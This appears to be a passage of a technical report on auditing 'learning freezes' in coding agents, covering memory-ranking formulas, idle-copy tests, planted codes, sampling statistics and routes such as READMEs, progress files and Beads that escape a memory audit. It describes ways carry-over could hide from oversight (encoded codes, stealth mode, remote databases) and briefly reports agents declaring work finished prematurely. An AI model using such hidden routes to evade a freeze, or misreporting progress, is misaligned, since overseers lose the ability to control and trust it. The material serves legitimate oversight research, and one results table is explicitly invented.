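*Generative Agents* (2023), an early example, describes a simulated village whose inhabitants run on a language model. The system chooses memories for an agent's context by adding three scores: relevance to the situation, importance and recency. Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for each hour of game time since the agent last retrieved the memory. Before scaling, a memory the agent has just retrieved has a recency of 1, and one it hasn't retrieved for a week of game time has 0.43. Retrieving a memory therefore makes the agent more likely to retrieve it again.

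Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, borrowed a formula for human forgetting:

$$R = e^{-t/S}$$

$R$ is how well the system retains a memory, $t$ is the time since the last recall, and $S$ is the memory's strength, which starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to $S$ and resets $t$ to 0. With $t$ in days, $R$ falls to 0.05 after three days if the agent never recalls the memory, and to 0.22 three days after a single recall.

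Newer systems still use this idea. The agent in *MAGNET* (2026), which operates apps through their screens, ranks memories with a similar formula based on how often and how recently it retrieved them. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) uses MemoryBank's rule and also deletes memories whose retention falls too low. In that system, reading helps determine which memories survive, so a freeze has to stop the deletions as well.

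Two current products rank memories by use without changing their text. Mem0's *Memory Decay* describes a feature, off by default, that multiplies each memory's search score by a factor between 0.3 and 1.5, depending on how recently and how often searches have returned it. Switching the feature off restores the old ranking at once, but the service keeps the access history and uses it again if someone switches the feature back on.

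Redis' *Recency Boost* describes a similar feature that is on by default. With the standard settings, a memory's score is

$$0.8\,s + 0.12 \cdot 2^{-a/30} + 0.08 \cdot 2^{-r/7}$$

where $s$ is its similarity to the query, $a$ is the number of days since somebody created it, and $r$ is the number of days since its last access. The last term can add at most 0.08, so a recent access can outweigh a lead in similarity only if that lead is smaller than 0.1.

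Suppose the team keeps its procedures in such a store as separate notes. One note recommends `--workers 4`, and another recommends running the tests one at a time on slow machines. In session 4, the agent searches for the cause of the failing tests, and the search returns only the note about slow machines. A day later, in session 5, the agent searches for how to run the tests. Both notes are now 30 days old, and apart from the search in session 4, nobody has accessed either for 15 days.

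| Note | Similarity to the query | Score if session 4 never ran | Score after session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use `--workers 4` | 0.70 | 0.638 | 0.638 |
| On slow machines, run the tests one at a time | 0.66 | 0.606 | 0.660 |

Session 4 moved the second note to the top of the results without changing the text of either note. If the harness loads only the first result, session 5 will run the tests one at a time, which is the lesson from session 4.

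A snapshot of such a store has to include the access times, but taking it can change them, because Redis also updates the access time when a program fetches a memory by its identifier. An auditor who exports the memories one by one may therefore change their ranking. *MemX* (2026) describes a memory system that counts accesses separately from retrievals. In its worked example, the order of two memories reverses depending on which of the two records the ranking uses.

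The simplest remedy is to switch off ranking by use during the freeze. In the Redis product, teams can turn off the whole boost in a search request, or set the weight of the last access to 0. Many teams won't have to do either, because agent memory systems generally treat a search as a read that changes nothing, according to *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026). The paper describes this as a weakness, because outdated facts are then ranked on the same terms as useful ones.

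Researchers are building systems that learn more from each search. *The Retriever Should Remember* (2026) uses the term "retrieval memory" for a record of which memories have helped with which needs. Its method aims to improve results for new queries too, so a search in session 4 could affect a different question in session 5. *MEMOIR* (2026) raises a memory's importance only when the model was confident in the answer it gave with that memory. But the system also uses a count of every retrieval in its ranking, so even an unhelpful search can affect later results.

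### How much the ranking matters

Hu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents*, measured the effect of access history while keeping the stored text fixed. Their method lowers the rank of frequently retrieved memories, to make room for others. In the simplest version, a memory that searches have returned $n$ times keeps this share of its score:

$$1 - 0.5 \cdot \frac{n}{n+3}$$

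Hu and colleagues ran a keyword search on 1,527 questions about long conversations and measured how much of the evidence for each answer appeared in the first ten results. Three retrievals cut this score by 25%, and 32 cut it by about 46%.

With no access history, the search found 51.9% of the evidence. Setting the access count to 32 for the irrelevant memories in the top ten raised this to 57.3%, while doing the same for the relevant memories lowered it to 22.0%. The same stored text can therefore give results 35 percentage points apart. These settings are artificial extremes, and the access counts that built up in ordinary use changed the result by only 1.5 points.

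Another of their tests resembles a freeze. The system built up its counts on the first three-quarters of each conversation's questions. It then answered the remaining 386 questions twice, once with the counts fixed and once with the counts still changing. The search found 68.9% of the evidence both times, but the first ten results differed on 306 questions. Most of the changes involved irrelevant memories. Only four questions gained or lost evidence, and the gains and losses cancelled out.

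An auditor who compared only the percentages would have seen no effect from continued use, even though 79% of the lists had changed. No language model read those lists, so the test doesn't show whether an agent would have acted differently. When Hu and colleagues had a model answer questions, a trained version of their method raised scores by 0.7 to 3.4 points across 15 combinations of benchmark and memory system. Access history can therefore affect answers, but its average effect in ordinary use seems modest.

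### Changes that don't come from a session

Rankings can also change because time passes. Elastic, a search-software company, describes a memory system for Claude Code that ranks recent memories higher. The Redis formula also includes a term for age, and the example below shows how it can reverse a ranking during a freeze.

Suppose the team freezes a store on the day it adds a new note. An older note, written 30 days earlier but last accessed at the same time, matches a certain query better by 0.05, which adds 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 points to its score. The new note gets 0.06 more for its age, so it ranks first. That advantage halves every 30 days. After about 18 days it drops below 0.04 and the older note ranks first, even if the agent has run no sessions.

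A provider may also change the model behind a name, which can affect every answer. Both changes are drift, meaning they would have occurred anyway, and neither carries information from one session to another. The table separates drift from carry-over for the cases so far.

| What happens after the freeze | Carry-over or drift? | Would an idle copy of the agent change too? |
|---|---|---|
| Searches in session 4 update access times | carry-over | no |
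| Session 4 changes a skill's success rate, as in *Memento-Skills* | carry-over | no |
| Memories get older | drift | yes |
| The provider changes the model | drift | yes |
| A colleague's searches update access times | drift, unless session 4 prompted the searches | only if she searches its store too |

### Comparing a working copy with an idle one

As the last column suggests, a team can test the claim of unchanged behaviour directly by comparing an agent that has worked with one that has sat idle.

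1. On the day of the freeze, the team duplicates everything the agent can read or change, including the store, its access times, the repository and the tickets.
2. One copy works for several sessions while the other stays idle.
3. On the same day, both copies face the same new tasks, each in a new session.
4. After every task, the team restores the copy to its state before the tests, so that one test can't influence the next.

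Each copy needs its own repository. If they share one, the idle copy will also read the README line about `--serial`. Both copies will then run the tests the same way, and the comparison will miss the carry-over.

Testing both copies on the same day removes most drift from the comparison, because their memories have aged equally and the provider offers both the same model. The team should still alternate between the copies in case the provider changes something during the day.

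The working copy also contains finished work, so it may do better on a task because session 4 fixed a bug, as the team intended. To allow for this, the team can add the approved fixes to the idle copy before the tests. Any remaining difference beyond chance then comes from something the team did not approve.

The success rate alone is a poor measure of whether behaviour has changed. In the bug-fixing runs by Xu and colleagues, memories changed what agents did while the success rate stayed almost the same. So the team should also record which memories each search returned, how many steps the agent took, and which test command it tried first.

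### Planting a fact

A lesson such as `--serial` is hard to recognise in this test because an agent may think of the flag unaided, so the team plants a fact that an agent is very unlikely to guess. The team sets up a test server that requires a code of 12 random letters. In session 4, the server's error message reveals the code. The team then removes the code from the message and gives later sessions tasks that need the server. There are about $10^{17}$ possible codes, so an agent that enters the right one has almost certainly received it from session 4.

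The team should choose a new code for each repetition so that it can tell which session a leaked code came from. It must also keep its own record of the codes where the agent can't read it. The team can check this with a copy of the agent that never saw the code, because that copy should never use it.

Even so, if no later session uses the code, the freeze may not be the reason. *IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models apply what they have learnt without a reminder. Each model received a lesson, then distracting material, then a task where the lesson applied, and only its first attempt counted. The best model scored 65.3%, although each test was one short conversation. So a model may fail to apply a lesson that is still in its context.

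Qin and colleagues also found that models scored 75.0% when the lesson was to prefer something, but 17.6% when it was to avoid something. A planted fact should therefore tell the agent what to use rather than what to avoid. Scoring only the first attempt suits a lesson like `--serial`, because the agent could rediscover it on the second. Any use of the server code counts, even after a long search through old files.

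To test whether the agent would save and use such a code, the team needs another copy with memory writes enabled. The results below are invented.

| Frozen copy used the code | Write-enabled copy used the code | What the team can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 300 trials | 240 of 300 | The agent uses such codes when it can save them, and the frozen copy did not do so in these trials |
| 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 | Almost nothing, since the agent failed to use the code even without a freeze |
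| 12 of 300 | 240 of 300 | The code reached later sessions in spite of the freeze |

Because the code is unusual, the team can also search for it. After session 4, a text search of the files, databases and tickets may show where the agent left the code, even if no later session has used it. The search will miss the code if the agent split it up or encoded it.

### How many trials a test needs

Chance alone will make two identical copies score differently. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the true success rates of the two copies. The number of independent trials that each copy needs is approximately

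$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\; \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of the comparisons in which the copies don't differ. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it detects a real difference of the chosen size four times out of five.

To tell a success rate of 60% from one of 65%, each copy needs 7.84 × 0.4675 / 0.0025 trials, or about 1,470. About 80 per copy are enough to tell 60% from 80%. With 100 trials per copy, the team can reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more, so finding no significant difference does not rule out a moderate amount of learning.

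If each later session uses the planted code with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no use in 300 independent trials is $(1-p)^{300}$. This equals 5% when $p$ is 0.99%, so a result of zero puts the 95% upper bound on $p$ near 1%. At that rate, an agent would still use the code in about ten of every 1,000 sessions.

Both calculations assume independent trials, and repeated tasks break that assumption. Suppose a copy attempts 49 tasks 30 times each, which makes 1,470 trials. If a task is easy, the copy will succeed on most of its 30 attempts, so the later attempts add little information about other tasks. A standard formula for the effective number of trials is

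$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of attempts per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the 1,470 trials are worth about 150. Comparing the two copies task by task recovers some of the loss, because each task is equally hard for both. But the effect of a lesson can also vary between tasks, and more attempts at the same 49 tasks won't show how it affects others.

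The loss can be greater for the planted fact. Suppose the 300 trials come from ten sessions that revealed a code, each followed by 30 later sessions. Whether a code carries over may depend entirely on whether the agent wrote it down in the session that revealed it. If so, the team has only ten independent trials, and if no code carries over, the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%. The team should repeat the whole sequence many times, with a new code and a fresh copy each time.

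The same holds for the idle-copy comparison, where thousands of tests on one working copy measure the effect of the particular sessions that copy ran. The team needs several working copies with different histories to learn what such sessions usually do. Hu and colleagues faced a similar problem because their questions came from only ten conversations, so they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole conversations instead of single questions.

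### Why an exact replay is difficult

If the model always gave the same answer to the same text, the team would need far fewer trials. The team could run each task once per copy, and any difference in the answers would show that the copies had received different texts.

Models normally choose each token at random, according to the probabilities they have computed. At a setting called temperature 0, a model always takes the most probable token, but its output often still varies between runs of the same prompt, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) reports the lab's finding that 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 gave 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and began to diverge at the 103rd.

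The cause is rounding, combined with how servers group requests. A computer rounds the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. On most machines, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, whereas 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that even if the calculation repeats exactly for a given batch, the result can still depend on which batch a request joins. Other customers' traffic can therefore change an answer even when the random seed is fixed, because the seed controls only the random choice of tokens.

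When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks. *AgentReplay* (2026) describes how one changed token leads to a different continuation. In an agent, that token may belong to a command, whose output changes everything the agent reads afterward. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites tests by Atil and colleagues (2024) in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature 0. A gap of that size between a working copy and an idle one would therefore not prove carry-over unless the team had repeated the runs.

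Engineers can remove this source of variation by making the calculation independent of the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab tested this, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead at about 61.5%, and the developers of the model server SGLang later cut it to about 34%. Another project, LLM-42, enforces repeatability only for requests that need it, so most traffic avoids the overhead.

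Teams that run their own model can use these methods. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) found that a local model handling one request at a time repeats its answers exactly if the seed is fixed. The paper adds that some current frontier models may not accept a temperature setting. Exact replay stops working when the hardware or software changes. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* therefore treats a replay as valid only within one fixed set-up, so a team can't compare today's answers with ones it recorded before a server upgrade.

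With a hosted model, the team has to measure the noise. It can run two idle copies on the same tasks and see how much they differ. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* recommends against reporting any effect smaller than the difference between such unchanged replays.

The team can check the first step without running the model, by comparing the inputs to the two copies of the agent. If the harness gives both copies exactly the same text, and the server holds no leftover cache for either, their first actions have the same probabilities. The team can't check the rest of the session this way, because what the agent reads next depends on its first action.

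### Finding a route that nobody listed

Hashes and diffs cover only the places the team thought to include. A behavioural test measures what the agent does, so it can reveal carry-over through a forgotten volume, a ranking table or a cache at the provider, but only if the test copies include that place. If the team duplicates the files but leaves both copies connected to the same outside service, they may share whatever the working copy left there, and comparing them may not reveal the carry-over.

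The test also covers only the facts and tasks that the team tries. If the agent learns in session 4 how to restore a backup, but no test task involves a backup, the two copies will behave alike, just as the agent in *Memento-Skills* had no use for most of its improved skills on GAIA. Results for a planted code also may not apply to other lessons. An agent might write down an odd server code but not a general habit, or might avoid saving the code because it looks like a password.

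If a planted code reaches a later session, the team still has to find out how it got there. They can narrow this down by running four copies of the setup, one for each combination of memory store and workspace (the files and services the agent works with). The store is either frozen or writable, and the workspace is either left as it was after session 4 or restored to its earlier state.

| Memory store | Workspace | Possible route for the code |
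|---|---|---|
| writable | kept | memory, workspace or something else |
| writable | restored | memory or something else |
| frozen | kept | workspace or something else |
| frozen | restored | something else, such as a cache or a fault in the freeze |

The running example is the third row, where the team has frozen the three memory files but the agent can still edit the repository. The frozen-count test by Hu and colleagues doesn't cover this case. They held the memories' text fixed and varied only the ranking, and their system had no workspace where an agent could leave a note, so their results don't show how much a coding agent can carry over through its repository while its memory store is frozen.

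## Can an agent learn through its surroundings alone?

If an agent can learn through its repository alone, freezing its memory store still leaves it a major way to learn. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents improve through trial and error guided by rewards, have long studied agents that use their environment as memory. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea mathematically.

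### Observations that guarantee a past

Martin and colleagues call an observation an artifact if it guarantees that the agent observed something else earlier. Let $O_t$ be what the agent observes at time $t$. An observation $o$ is an artifact of a different observation $o'$ if, whenever $O_t = o$, there was an earlier time $t'$ at which $O_{t'} = o'$.

In the paper's example, Alice reads a few pages of a book at a time. She folds the corner of the page when she stops and unfolds it when she picks the book up again. A folded page guarantees that she saw an unfolded page earlier, so it is an artifact. It also means she doesn't need to remember the page number.

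The definition requires certainty, which a repository seldom offers. A README line recommending `--serial` would be an artifact of a successful test run only if nobody could write it without having seen such a run, but a colleague could write it from a guess. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that many external memories are less than certain and leave these for future work. An agent can still benefit from a line that is only probably right.

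Their main result, the Artifact Reduction Theorem, concerns how much of its past an agent needs to store. Let $H$ be a history with $m > 1$ observations, including an artifact and the observation it refers to. Then there is a shorter history $H'$, with $m - 1$ observations, such that

$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H')$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The shorter history therefore contains as much information about the next observation as the full one.

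The proof removes the observation that the artifact refers to. If the agent made that observation $k$ steps before the artifact, a standard rule of information theory gives

$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H') + I(O_{t+1}; O_{t-k} \mid H')$$

The last term is what the removed observation adds once $H'$ is known. It is zero because $H'$ still contains the artifact, which determines the removed observation. Several artifacts allow several observations to be removed, provided each artifact refers to a different observation.

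This proof needs a slightly stronger definition, because it assumes that the artifact determines when the earlier observation happened, while the definition guarantees only that it happened at some time. If Alice could have seen the unfolded page on either Monday or Tuesday, the folded corner may not determine what she saw on Monday, and deleting Monday from the record could lose information.

### A test for memory outside the agent

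The theorem does not show whether an agent will use an artifact. To test this, Martin and colleagues compare an environment with an "artifactless copy", which has the same possible observations, actions and rewards but makes the artifacts unreliable. When an agent sees $o$ in the copy, the probability that $o'$ came earlier is at most $1 - \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, for instance, at least one folded corner in ten would be there by accident.

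An agent's capacity is the number of weights it can adjust while learning. They say an agent externalises memory if no agent of the same design, with equal or lower capacity, does as well in the copy as the first agent does in the original. In their experiments, they look for a smaller agent with artifacts that does at least as well as a larger one without them. The difference in capacity is an upper limit on how much memory the smaller agent has moved into its surroundings.

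The experiments took place on a grid of 13 by 13 cells, where the agent had to find an unmarked goal. Each cell had its own faint pattern of black and white pixels, and the agent saw at most the nine cells around it. Reaching the goal earned one point and sent the agent back to the start. Martin and colleagues ran each set-up with 30 random seeds, once with a path visible on the floor and once without. (The control was therefore a grid with no path, which is simpler than the noisy copy in the definition.)

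The experiments tested two kinds of learner. The linear learner scores each move by multiplying every pixel it sees by a weight and adding up the results. The other, called DQN, uses a small neural network. The table gives the linear learner's average points, which equal the average number of times it reached the goal.

| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path drawn on the floor | Path left by the agent itself |
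|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 8,085 |

Martin and colleagues report that linear agents with fewer than 256 weights per action could not reach the goal without a path, but reached it reliably when they could see the shortest one. The contrast is less absolute in their totals, where agents with 64 weights and no path still reached the goal about 1,900 times. The effect is still large, since agents with 16 weights that could see the shortest path did about as well as agents with 400 weights and no path.

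Some of this effect may come from how much of the image the agent sees rather than from memory. A linear agent with fewer weights also sees a smaller part of the image, down to a patch of four by four pixels. In a patch that small, a few pixels of path are a better guide to where to go than a few pixels of noise. The neural learners always saw the whole image and gained less. For a network with three layers of 16 units, the average rose from 3,658 to 4,313.

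Paths that didn't show the best route helped too. Linear agents with 256 weights scored 8,292 when the floor showed a random walk, more than agents with 400 weights and no path. Geometric landmarks also helped the 256-weight agents, so they weren't just following a line to the goal. They could presumably use any distinctive mark to tell one place from another.

But the experimenters drew all these paths and landmarks, so they held nothing that the agent had experienced. The last column of the table is the relevant one for a freeze, because there each of the agent's moves left a faint trail that gradually disappeared. The agent wasn't rewarded for leaving or following trails. It made a record simply by moving around, much as a coding agent might leave useful files behind without meaning to.

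These trails had a smaller effect. Agents with 256 weights and a trail beat agents with 400 weights and no trail, and the difference was statistically significant. This was a fairly easy comparison, because without a trail the 400-weight agents had done worse than the 256-weight agents. Among 256-weight agents, the trail produced a gain of 11%. The evidence was weaker at 400 weights, where the effect was significant only at the 0.11 level and agents with 576 weights and no trail did slightly better on average. Martin and colleagues tested only the linear learner here, because DQN couldn't learn the task while the floor kept changing.

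All of these agents updated their weights during the experiments. An agent that began with random weights had to learn how to use a trail, and it stored that knowledge internally. The experiments therefore show that an agent needs less internal memory when its surroundings hold some of the information, but they don't show that an agent with fixed weights can learn.

### A rule that never changes

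A small example supplies the missing step. Suppose a very simple coding agent has no memory at all and follows the same rule in every session:

1. Look in the README for a line that begins "Test command". If there is one, run that command.
2. If there isn't, run the tests with no flag, then with `--serial`, then with `--no-cache`, and stop as soon as they pass.
3. Write the command that passed into the README.

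The table shows what this agent does in two projects, neither of which has such a line at first.

| | Tests pass only with `--serial` | Tests pass only with `--no-cache` |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in session 4 | no flag, `--serial` | no flag, `--serial`, `--no-cache` |
| README after session 4 | Test command: `--serial` | Test command: `--no-cache` |
| Attempts in session 5 | `--serial` | `--no-cache` |

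In session 5 the agent gets it right the first time in both projects. The rule is the same throughout, but the agent does something different in each project because of what happened in session 4. If somebody deletes the line from the README, the agent repeats the same trial and error in the next session.

In symbols, let $r_n$ be the README at the start of session $n$, $f$ the part of the rule that picks the first command, and $g$ the part that updates the file. Then

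$$a_n = f(r_n), \qquad r_{n+1} = g(r_n, y_n)$$

where $a_n$ is the first command and $y_n$ is what the agent finds out when it runs the tests. A freeze on the weights and the memory store fixes $f$ and $g$. The first command can still change from session to session, because $r_n$ does.

Biologists call this kind of process stigmergy, a term the zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced in 1959 to explain how termites coordinate their building. Ants, for example, lay scent trails that guide other ants to food. Martin and colleagues note that stigmergy research has traditionally studied many simple agents with fixed policies. A colony can improve its route to food even if no ant changes how it responds to a scent.

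### Where the rule comes from

Somebody wrote the rule in the example by hand, but Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999), in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, trained agents to find such rules themselves. In one task, a cart has to drive from an unloading point to a loading point and back, but it can't see whether it is loaded. The places in between look the same in both directions. If the cart always responds to a given view in the same way, it will always drive in the same direction there and never complete the round trip.

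A single bit of external memory, which the cart can set or clear, solves the problem. The cart sets the bit at the unloading point and drives right while the bit is set. At the loading point it clears the bit and drives left until it gets back to the unloading point. On a version with five locations, most training runs settled on the best possible solution, which takes nine steps.

After training, the cart's policy is a fixed table that gives an action for each combination of view and bit. The cart can turn around at the right moment without any change to the table. It learned during training to leave a mark and act on it, and the mark shows whether it is on its way out or back. If a learning freeze only stops the training, the cart can still use its bit.

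The habit can be hard to learn. In *The act of remembering*, Toro Icarte, Valenzano, Klassen and colleagues (2020) gave agents one bit of memory in a small task that required tracking whether gravity was on. Neither of the two learning methods they tried could use the bit consistently. One reason they give is that the agent can change the bit regardless of what has happened, so it means nothing when the agent reads it later.

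A language model can already write an instruction in plain words and follow one that it finds, and many harnesses include instructions to keep notes. An agent built on such a model may therefore already have the habit of writing notes and following them when the freeze begins.

### How far a fixed model can go

The agent in the README example can only choose among three commands that its rule already lists. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) shows that a language model with fixed weights and an external memory has no such limit in principle.

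Without one, a deterministic model that reads a text of limited length is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. Schuurmans connected a model called Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a memory that works like a dictionary, storing a value under each name. The system then repeats a short cycle:

1. It fetches the next prompt from a memory entry called `op` and fills in any values that the prompt refers to.
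2. The model answers the prompt.
3. A simple program finds the assignments in the answer, such as a new value for one entry, and saves them to memory.
4. One of these assignments normally puts a different prompt into `op`, and the cycle starts again. It ends when `op` contains the word "halt".

With 15 such prompts, Schuurmans made the system imitate a universal Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can carry out any computation if it has enough memory. This machine has 15 states and reads a long tape of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time. In state A, for instance, it leaves the symbol unchanged and moves one position to the right, then switches to state B if the symbol was a 0 or stays in state A if it was a 1.

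Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state ignores the symbol, so there are 29 cases. Schuurmans ran the model on all 29 and got the correct answer each time. Because every step of every computation is one of these cases, this proved that the whole system works.

A learning algorithm is a computation, so a fixed model with enough memory could in principle run one and store everything it learns outside its weights. Freezing the weights therefore does not limit what the whole system can learn to do.

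This result shows only what is possible. Schuurmans wrote the prompts, and the model didn't come up with a learning algorithm or start running one on its own. The result also requires unlimited memory, which no repository has. The set-up was brittle too. It didn't work with every model Schuurmans tried, and he couldn't get reliable answers to instructions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else". Current models are far more capable, so the brittleness probably matters less now than in 2023.

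A later paper, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), describes the need for a separate program to pass text between the model and the memory as a weakness of the result. It also finds that a model can achieve universality without external memory, by generating text. This matters less for a freeze, where external memory is important because it lasts, whether or not it adds computing power.

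Graviet and Shah's experiment comes closest to a direct test. New agents mostly succeeded with an earlier agent's database and always failed without it, but the database mostly carried over half-finished work on the same task. A README line about `--serial` would be a clearer case of learning because it would also help with other tasks.

### Is it learning, or just a different environment?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that session 4 improved only the repository and that the agent learnt nothing. Better signposts help a town's visitors find the station more quickly, but they don't improve the visitors' sense of direction.

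In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) reject this distinction. They imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address in it and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

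They add a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto but has 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, so he walks there. The only difference between the twins is outside their bodies, yet it explains what each does. Two copies of a coding agent with the same weights and memory store but different README files are in the same position.

Clark and Chalmers reject the alternative view that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. They say this adds "one step too many", since every explanation of what Otto does would then have to mention the notebook, and nobody explains Inga's actions through her beliefs about her own memory.

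Clark and Chalmers count only some external records as beliefs. Otto's notebook qualifies because he nearly always consults it when it is relevant, can easily get at the information and trusts what he finds. They consider it debatable whether he must also have consciously accepted the information when he wrote it down. By these standards, a README that the agent opens in every session is a good candidate, unlike a remark in an old ticket that it may never open again.

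In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), the philosopher Robert Rupert replies that people can depend heavily on external aids without those aids becoming part of their minds. He also argues that notebooks and human memory work too differently to be the same kind of thing. For example, suppose people memorise a list of married couples and then hear that everyone has divorced and married someone else. They learn the new couples more slowly than they would learn a list of new names, because their memory of the old pairs interferes. Someone who writes both lists in a notebook should not have this problem.

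People also remember a word pair such as "cow" and "ball" better if they make up a sentence connecting the words than if they read someone else's. A notebook stores both sentences equally well. Rupert didn't run the notebook versions of these experiments, but their outcome is hard to doubt.

His reply is persuasive about people, who have a memory inside their heads to compare with the notebook. It doesn't help the sceptic much with language-model agents, because their declared memory is also a notebook. Both `procedures.md` and `README.md` are text files outside the model, and the agent may read them with the same tools. If a line in the README doesn't count as learning because it is outside the model, the same line in `procedures.md` doesn't count either, and freezing the memory store has never prevented any learning.

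An agent is more likely to see its memory files than the README, because the harness loads the memory files in every session, whereas the agent has to happen to open the README. But this is a difference of degree. Some harnesses also load files from the repository automatically, and an agent that is about to run tests is quite likely to look for instructions.

A checklist may not settle the matter. Citing research on forgetting and on how people judge their own memories, Michaelian points out in *Is external memory memory?* (2012) that human memory itself fails most of Clark and Chalmers's criteria. Martin and colleagues use three requirements that draw on Michaelian's work: a memory should improve decisions, be open to change, and go through some process that selects what is relevant. They argue that the trails on their grid meet all three. But their agents selected what was relevant through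 continued learning, which a frozen agent can't do. A frozen language model would have to select relevant notes using the judgement it acquired in training.

A learning freeze concerns how an agent acts later, so a lesson in a README, a progress file or an issue tracker can break it. The team doesn't need to decide whether these records are part of the agent's mind.

The sceptic is right that some changes to the surroundings aren't learning, such as a line about `--serial` added by a colleague who has never seen the agent's work. Such a line counts as learning when it depends on what happened in session 4. It does in the fixed-rule example, because the README would have recommended `--no-cache` if that flag had worked instead.

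## Where do working agents leave state that a memory audit misses?

Many developers already depend on agents using their environment as memory. A large programming task doesn't fit in one context window, so the agent works on it over several sessions, and each session has to find out what the previous ones did. The project folder is a convenient place for that information because every session opens it anyway.

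### Progress files and the Git log

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes a method for tasks that take hours or days. It compares such a task to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. The method uses one prompt for the first session and another for all later sessions.

In the first session, the agent writes an initialisation script, a log called `claude-progress.txt` and a list of the features the finished program should have. It also makes the first Git commit. The list for a copy of the claude.ai website had more than 200 features. Each entry describes a feature, gives the steps for testing it and has a field called `passes`, which starts as `false`.

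Every later session starts with no memory. The agent works out where it is by reading the progress file and the Git log, which lists past commits and their messages. The feature list shows which features still fail. The agent then makes some progress, leaves the code tidy enough for someone else to continue, and updates its notes for the next session.

Anthropic developed this method after seeing two kinds of failure. Sometimes the agent tried to build the whole program at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so the next session had to guess what had happened. Other times, a later session saw that much of the program already existed and declared the job finished.

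Some harnesses also start new sessions more often than they have to. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so it added context resets to the harness. Each reset empties the agent's context, so a single task can span many sessions, and the agent depends on its files to carry state between them.

A learning freeze is awkward to apply to an agent's working notes because they hold both work and lessons. The agent may set a feature's `passes` field to `true` and then add "the tests pass only with `--serial`" to the progress file. The agent can't continue a long task if the team bans these files, but allowing them means lessons can carry over even though the declared memory store is empty.

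In a later post, Anthropic described the method as handing off "artifacts to carry context across sessions" and said that other developers had reached similar conclusions.

### Beads, an issue tracker for agents

Beads is an open-source issue tracker, run with the command `bd`, that replaces such notes with a database of tasks. Its README, Beads' *bd* (2026), calls it "a persistent, structured memory for coding agents".

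Each task in the database can depend on others. An agent runs `bd ready` to list unblocked tasks, claims one, and closes it when done, which unblocks any tasks that were waiting for it. A new session can therefore find its next task without knowing anything about earlier sessions. Agents can also send each other messages through the tracker, and Beads summarises old closed tasks to save context.

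Two other commands are closer to what people usually mean by learning. An agent uses `bd remember` to save a sentence about the project and `bd prime` to print all the saved sentences with instructions for using the tracker. The Beads documentation gives the example of a memory named `always-run-tests-with-race-flag`, which is almost the same lesson as `--serial`.

By default, setting up Beads adds instructions to `AGENTS.md`, a file that many coding agents load when they start. As recently as April 2026, Beads asked developers to add a line to that file themselves. For agents that Beads doesn't support directly, the README now suggests a short instruction to use `bd remember` for lasting memories and not to create `MEMORY.md` files. An auditor who searched such a project for files with "memory" in their names might find none, because the agent had saved its lessons with `bd remember` instead.

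Beads normally keeps its database in a hidden folder inside the project, though it can also use an external server. Machines share the data through the project's Git server, under a separate reference called `refs/dolt/data`, which a comparison of two code branches doesn't cover. If the agent has already uploaded the database, destroying the sandbox doesn't remove the lessons in it, because the next session can download them again.

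The project folder may also contain a text file called `issues.jsonl`, but a hash of it could miss changes to the agent's memory. According to Beads, this file contains only the issues table. It leaves out the database's history and other tables, so it may also leave out the sentences saved with `bd remember`, which Beads stores as key-value pairs.

A team that chose Beads together would presumably list it as a memory store and freeze it. An audit is more likely to miss it if one developer installed it alone. Beads has a "stealth" mode for personal use on shared projects, which keeps its files out of the main repository, so colleagues who review the commits would see no sign of it.

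### What coding agents keep between sessions

In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, each fixed at one version, and compared what 12 of them keep from session to session. The comparison table leaves out Moatless Tools.

| What the harness keeps | Agents | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
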